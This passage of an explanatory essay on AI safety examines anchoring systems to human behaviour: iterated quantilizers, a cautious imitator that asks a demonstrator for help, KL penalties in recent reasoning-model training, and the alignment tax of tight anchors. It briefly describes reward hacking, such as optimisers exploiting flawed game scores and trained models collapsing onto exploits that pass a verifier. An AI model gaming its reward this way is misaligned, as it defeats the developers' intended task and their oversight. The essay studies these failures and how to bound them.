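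In principle, this could produce the kind of reward function Christiano hoped for, one that becomes more capable along with the system. But the guarantee gets weaker with every round. If the first prior has a probability c of producing a catastrophic system, the probability of catastrophe is at most c/q after one round and c/qᴿ after R rounds. With c at one in a trillion and q = 0.1, this limit is 1% after ten rounds and 100% after twelve, which is no guarantee. Demski writes that quantilizers bound risk, "but iteration increases risk arbitrarily".

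The risk might stay small if each generation of systems were much better than the last at recognising catastrophes. If the risk halved each round, the total over any number of rounds would be less than twice the first round's risk. With q = 0.1, though, selection multiplies the risk by ten each round, so better judgement would have to reduce it by a factor of 20 to halve it. Demski does not see how to show that the improvement would be large enough. A commenter on the post suggests stopping unless each new system has a significantly lower chance of catastrophe, for example half. The earlier systems have to estimate that chance, so one bad estimate could make this rule fail.

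Demski also worries about drift. A quantilizer picks at random from its top fraction, so it will sometimes pick a system that supplies a poor score. The procedure then uses that score to judge the next generation and does nothing to correct the mistake. In the initial prior, Demski expects many equally coherent systems with other values for every system that fits the human feedback and has the intended values. Catastrophic systems would then be more common in the prior than the systems the developer wants, so the cap would give no protection.

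The discussion under the post produced two possible repairs. One is to draw each generation from small modifications of the current system, so that the developer only has to ensure that catastrophic modifications are rare. "Small" is hard to define, because a system might give nearly the same answers as before but prefer a very different score for the next round. The other is for the system to fall back on a safe policy outside a list of approved situations, which people extend over time. People then control how far the anchor moves, but the system can't do a task until the situations it involves are on the list.

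### An imitator that asks for help

Anchoring each step and moving the anchor both take a system into situations that its human demonstrators never faced. An ordinary imitator has to guess there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks a demonstrator instead. At every step:

1. The imitator weighs many possible models of the demonstrator according to how well they fit the demonstrator's past actions.
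2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, it uses the remainder as the probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives each 50%. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without help.

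The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the possible models. If the true model has an initial weight w, it stays on the list of plausible models forever with probability at least

1 − α/w.

While it does, the imitator never chooses an action more often than the demonstrator would. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ at a given step, the overall probability of any action is then at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. Over 100 steps with θ at 1%, the combined cap is about 2.7 times the demonstrator's probability, compared with 10²⁰⁰ times for the quantilizer that selects the top 1% at each step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so requests for help become rarer.

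The paper's main theorem is that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The numerical limit is extremely loose. With ten possible actions, w = 1%, α = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below roughly one in 10¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem is much more useful for things the demonstrator would never do, because the imitator doesn't do them either as long as the true model stays on the list.

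A small simulation went far better than the theorem requires. The imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the simulation was set up so that the true agent was one of the possible models, so it does not test that assumption, which is the one most likely to fail with real people.

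This imitator only copies people, so producing anything superhuman requires a separate optimiser anchored to it. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser that stays within a KL budget of the cautious imitator also stays within that budget of the real demonstrator. This holds because the cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so every log-ratio measured from it is at least as large. The same reasoning applies to an amplification cap. These guarantees fix the problem in their negative theorem, where a system stays close to an imitator but far from people. The optimiser must also be able to stop and ask for help, since there may be no acceptable action when the models disagree.

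The cautious imitator lowers u as well as d. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to people writing a certain proof, the imitator does too, however useful the proof is. The ratio d/u improves only if the plausible models disagree more about dangerous outputs than about useful ones. Cohen and colleagues promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

They also acknowledge that no practical version exists, and call finding a tractable approximation an open question. A collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. Models trained on similar data could all make the same mistake, and the system would not ask for help because the models agreed.

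*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a way of combining language models that resembles part of this design. It takes the lowest probability that any model gives each text, then scales these probabilities up so that they add to 1. In the earlier example, the 50% and 30% become 62.5% and 37.5%, so each action is 1.25 times as likely as its lowest probability. If the lowest probabilities added to only 0.1%, scaling would multiply them by 1,000. The cap is therefore loosest where the models disagree most, which is where the cautious imitator would ask for help.

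## What does a developer who keeps a tight anchor give up?

The cautious imitator gives up some ability for safety, and sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Every anchor requires a similar sacrifice, so a developer who could build a better or cheaper system without the anchor has a reason to drop it. A system's *competitiveness* is how close it comes, in ability and cost, to what the developer could build without the safety measure.

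### Ability and expense

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. A proposal is *training competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead, and *performance competitive* if the finished system would do the work people want advanced AI to do. He considers a proposal to do nothing as unacceptable as an unsafe one, because it would make the world no safer.

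AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats how soon a design could be ready as a separate consideration. Anchoring has an advantage here because a developer can run best-of-n on any model whose samples can be scored.

*Alignment tax* is another name for what the developer gives up. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance by the extra computing a safer model needs to match the less safe one. If a developer always has to generate two outputs and keep the better one (best-of-2), the tax is 100%. The post puts the tax for running best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but by its own definition the figure should be 30%, because each of those tasks needs three extra outputs. The measure applies only if more computing can make up for the lost performance.

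### The price of each nat

Suppose useful outputs have a total prior probability of u, and a verifier can recognise them. A system that samples from the prior needs about 1/u draws for each useful output. Producing useful outputs every time is a departure of D = log(1/u) nats from the prior, so

draws per useful output ≈ 1/u = eᴰ.

Each extra nat multiplies the cost by about 2.7. If a draw costs 10 cents, the costs are as follows.

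| Prior probability of useful outputs | Departure from the prior | Cost of each useful output |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 4.6 nats | €10 |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | €100,000 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 nats | €100 million |

A developer who only samples pays this price for every new useful output. Retraining the model on its selected outputs replaces most of this recurring cost with a one-time cost. Six rounds of retraining on the best tenth of outputs can make an output a million times as likely. If the developer keeps 10,000 outputs per round, the six rounds take 600,000 draws, which cost €60,000, plus the cost of the training itself. In the ideal case, where training copies the selected distribution exactly and the score ranks useful outputs first, every later draw is useful and costs 10 cents. With sampling alone, the first useful output would cost €100,000.

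The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of nats with sampling, but only in proportion to it with retraining, because each round of retraining adds 2.3 nats for the same ten draws per kept output.

The calculation assumes that the score distinguishes better failures from worse ones. If outputs only pass or fail, and one in a million passes, a round of 100,000 draws will probably contain nothing to train on. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that developers typically do not expect reinforcement learning to solve a problem that the starting model never solves in 50 attempts. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the chance of a success in 50 attempts is 0.005%. Training can therefore remove the need for heavy sampling to find similar solutions again, but only after the developer has found the first ones. A curriculum of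 easier problems may reduce the sampling needed to find those.

Retraining gives developers a reason to abandon the original anchor. While they rely on sampling, the compute required limits how far they can move from it, because each further 2.3 nats multiplies it by ten. Once they have retrained the model, an output takes the same compute whether the model is 5 nats or 50 nats from where it started. A developer who still keeps the model within 5 nats gives up ability that would take no extra compute to use.

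A developer can keep the anchor during training by adding a KL penalty, and the resulting model then needs only one draw to produce each anchored output. The remaining drawback is lost ability, which many developers have not been willing to accept.

### KL penalties in current training

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that developers tied all cutting-edge language models to a purely predictive base model with a KL penalty. Work on reasoning models published in 2025 and 2026 is more divided on using this penalty.

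The penalty is most common where the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a system trained only to maximise such a reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty usually anchors the system to a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. When the reward instead depends on whether an answer is correct, many developers see less need for a penalty.

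*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, describes removing the penalty for diverging from the original model. The model moved far from its starting point even with the penalty, and Mistral did not think the penalty justified the computing needed to keep a copy of the original. DAPO, a widely used training method, also omits the penalty because, according to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), such divergence is acceptable in reasoning training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo as other projects that dropped it. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported substantial improvements.

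The survey also describes a test by the Skywork-OR1 project. With the penalty, the model's divergence from its reference quickly fell towards zero, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition stopped rising. The project dropped the penalty because it kept the model close to the reference, as an anchor is supposed to do.

*APO* (2025) found more mixed results with models that reason about images. The model without a penalty did better on visual mathematics problems for most of training but later began to get worse, while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. The paper's explanation is that a model forgets things it used to know if it moves too far from its starting point. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trained much smaller models on tasks with many steps, the penalty had no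 noticeable effect on training.

Some recent projects depend on a penalty, but mainly to keep training stable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. When the developers removed the penalty, the probabilities from their training software drifted increasingly far from those of the software that generated the answers. The variety of outputs collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse in small-scale tests that gave a reward only at the end of each task. The penalty in those tests measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the system, so it did not tie the system to its starting point.

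Other developers move the reference on purpose. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can come to dominate training until the model hardly improves, so its developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that moving the reference worked better than keeping the original one with either a weaker penalty from the start or a penalty that shrank every round. A penalty with a moving reference does not limit the total change, so a model whose training report mentions a KL penalty may still have no anchor to human behaviour.

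### How strong the penalties are

When developers do use a fixed reference, the penalty is usually weak. *OThink-MR1* (2025) gives 0.04 as the default weight in GRPO, the algorithm that most of these projects build on. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a weight of 0.0001 worked better than 0.001.

For a reward between 0 and 1, the cap of exp(1/β) roughly indicates what the published weights would permit if training reached the exact solution.

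| Weight of the penalty (β) | Amplification cap |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 100 |
| 0.072 | One million |
| 0.04 (GRPO's default) | 72 billion |
| 0.001 | About 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.0001 | About 10⁴³⁴³ |

Suppose only a dangerous exploit scores 1, and everything else scores 0. With a penalty weight of 0.04, an exploit with a prior probability of one in a billion would make up 98.6% of the outputs, and one with a prior probability of one in a trillion would make up 6.7%. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty would hardly affect either. In practice, GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which usually makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward. But training stops well before it reaches the exact solution calculated here, so the actual amplification may be much smaller.

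A stronger weight is hard to use. When Cohen and colleagues tried a constant penalty in their experiment with the silent teacher, the agent ignored it as soon as it found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful, so they switched to a fixed budget. *OThink-MR1* similarly describes how a large weight holds back exploration early in training and a small one leads to instability later. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the loss of exploration to the direction in which developers usually measure KL divergence, which strongly favors outputs that were already probable under the original model.

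Even a very weak penalty can affect which outputs a trained model prefers. With the penalty, the exact solution multiplies the probabilities of all equally scored outputs by the same factor, so they keep their proportions from the prior. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a system trained without any penalty collapses to whichever valid strategies had the highest initial probability. This would remove exploits that pass the verifier if honest solutions were initially a thousand times more common, but would leave only exploits if those were more common, as they might be on the hardest tasks.

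All this evidence comes from developers who publish their training methods. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely do so for their most capable models, which may have been trained with stronger or weaker penalties.

### Ability lost in experiments

Direct tests of a tight anchor are few and old. In Carey's 2019 experiments, each of three games had a flawed score that an ordinary optimiser learned to exploit. In the driving task, the score rewarded moving to the right, so the optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. The hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

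Quantilizers beat these optimisers in all three games, but only one, the hopping robot's with q = 0.01 (a cap of 100), clearly beat plain imitation of the recorded human attempts. Even with the robot, caps of 2 to 10 brought no substantial improvement. Pinball had looked like the best case in theory, because it was the only game where the guarantee applied.

The quantilizers learned only from human attempts that scored well, which for the robot came mostly from Carey and a student volunteer. A system trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its best demonstrations. The optimisers did move far from the demonstrations, but in the wrong direction.

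Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious imitator would lose ability, and say that their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance". A forum post about when quantilizers are useful describes a similar limit for plain imitation. It argues that projects that imitate human reasoning, by simulating a brain or by dividing a problem into many small acts of human judgement, can basically produce only a system that thinks faster than people, not better.

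### What competition does to anchors

How much a developer can give up depends on what the system is for. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10% tax may be too high in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. Best-of-100, which gives a cap of 100, is a tax of 9,900%.

The post's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released with stricter safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The measures made DALL·E 2 harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and both rivals became more widely used. The post acknowledges that the measures may not have caused this, since the products differed in other ways.

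Some departures from the prior attract customers. People preferred OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. The post treats this as a negative tax, because training a model to follow instructions made it both more aligned and more useful. But it counts against tight anchoring, since a developer who kept GPT-3 unchanged would have had the tightest possible anchor and lost customers to a model less than a hundredth of its size.

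In 2017, one alignment researcher proposed a stricter standard, under which an alignment method succeeds if the share of total resources it uses shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Anchoring by sampling uses a growing share, because outputs further beyond human ability have lower prior probabilities, and each additional nat multiplies the sampling required. The researcher also argued that no one can use uncompetitive methods unilaterally for long. Without coordination, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and a country that restrained its own AI industry could fall behind a less careful rival.

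The same researcher expected society to accept some tax for reliable control, and expected coordination to become harder as the tax rises. An agreement to accept a 10% tax might hold, while one to accept a hundredfold tax would not.

### Whether modest gains are enough

The tax matters less when the system is not competing for customers. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that researchers who use AI to work on alignment could share their results freely, and that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost might be acceptable. If this research cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, as long as the tax did not compound with each generation of models. A hundredfold increase would make the research about as expensive as the system itself, which would be a lot but not absurd if the research prevented a catastrophe.

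A developer who accepts a hundredfold increase in cost can draw about 100 samples, which makes outputs with a prior probability of one in a hundred fairly likely to appear but does little for outputs at one in a million. Epoch estimated a cost of about $10,000 per solution for the Erdős conjectures with a heavily trained model. A hundredfold increase would raise that to $1 million, and a developer sampling from a model of human text might need to spend far more.

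The best argument for accepting modest gains is that many useful jobs need only a steady supply of good human-level work. The forum post on quantilizers gives two conditions for a quantilizer to be worth using, in addition to those behind its guarantee. Doing the task somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be sufficient, and the score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The post treated it as an open question whether any important task met these conditions.

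Hubinger considers one way to get more from human-level work, a system that imitates a person who can consult copies of the system. In the limit, this is equivalent to a huge tree of people asking one another questions. Such a system could be competitive if a person can always break a hard problem into easier parts, but it would fail on any problem that requires an intuitive insight the tree cannot reproduce. An anchor to human behaviour might then allow a great deal of progress on problems that can be broken down and little on those that need such insight.

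Speed and numbers help in a similar way. If 1,000 copies of a system each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. If each copy does a different useful job, the developer can use all the results, and the system stays as close to the prior as a single copy. But if all the copies attempt the same problem and the developer keeps only the successful attempt, this is best-of-n. Suppose a person has a one in 100,000 chance of solving the problem in a year. With one attempt per person-year, the copies would have about a 10% chance of solving it, but a dangerous output could also become up to 10,000 times as likely as under the prior.

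The argument against modest gains is that they exclude the results developers want most. In an interview, one alignment researcher imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject everything they do not understand, which would permanently rule out many of the things the system could do. A developer who keeps a tight anchor chooses rejection in advance. The 2017 proposal similarly argued that limiting systems to human-level performance would leave a huge amount of value unused, and that the limit would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to keep it.
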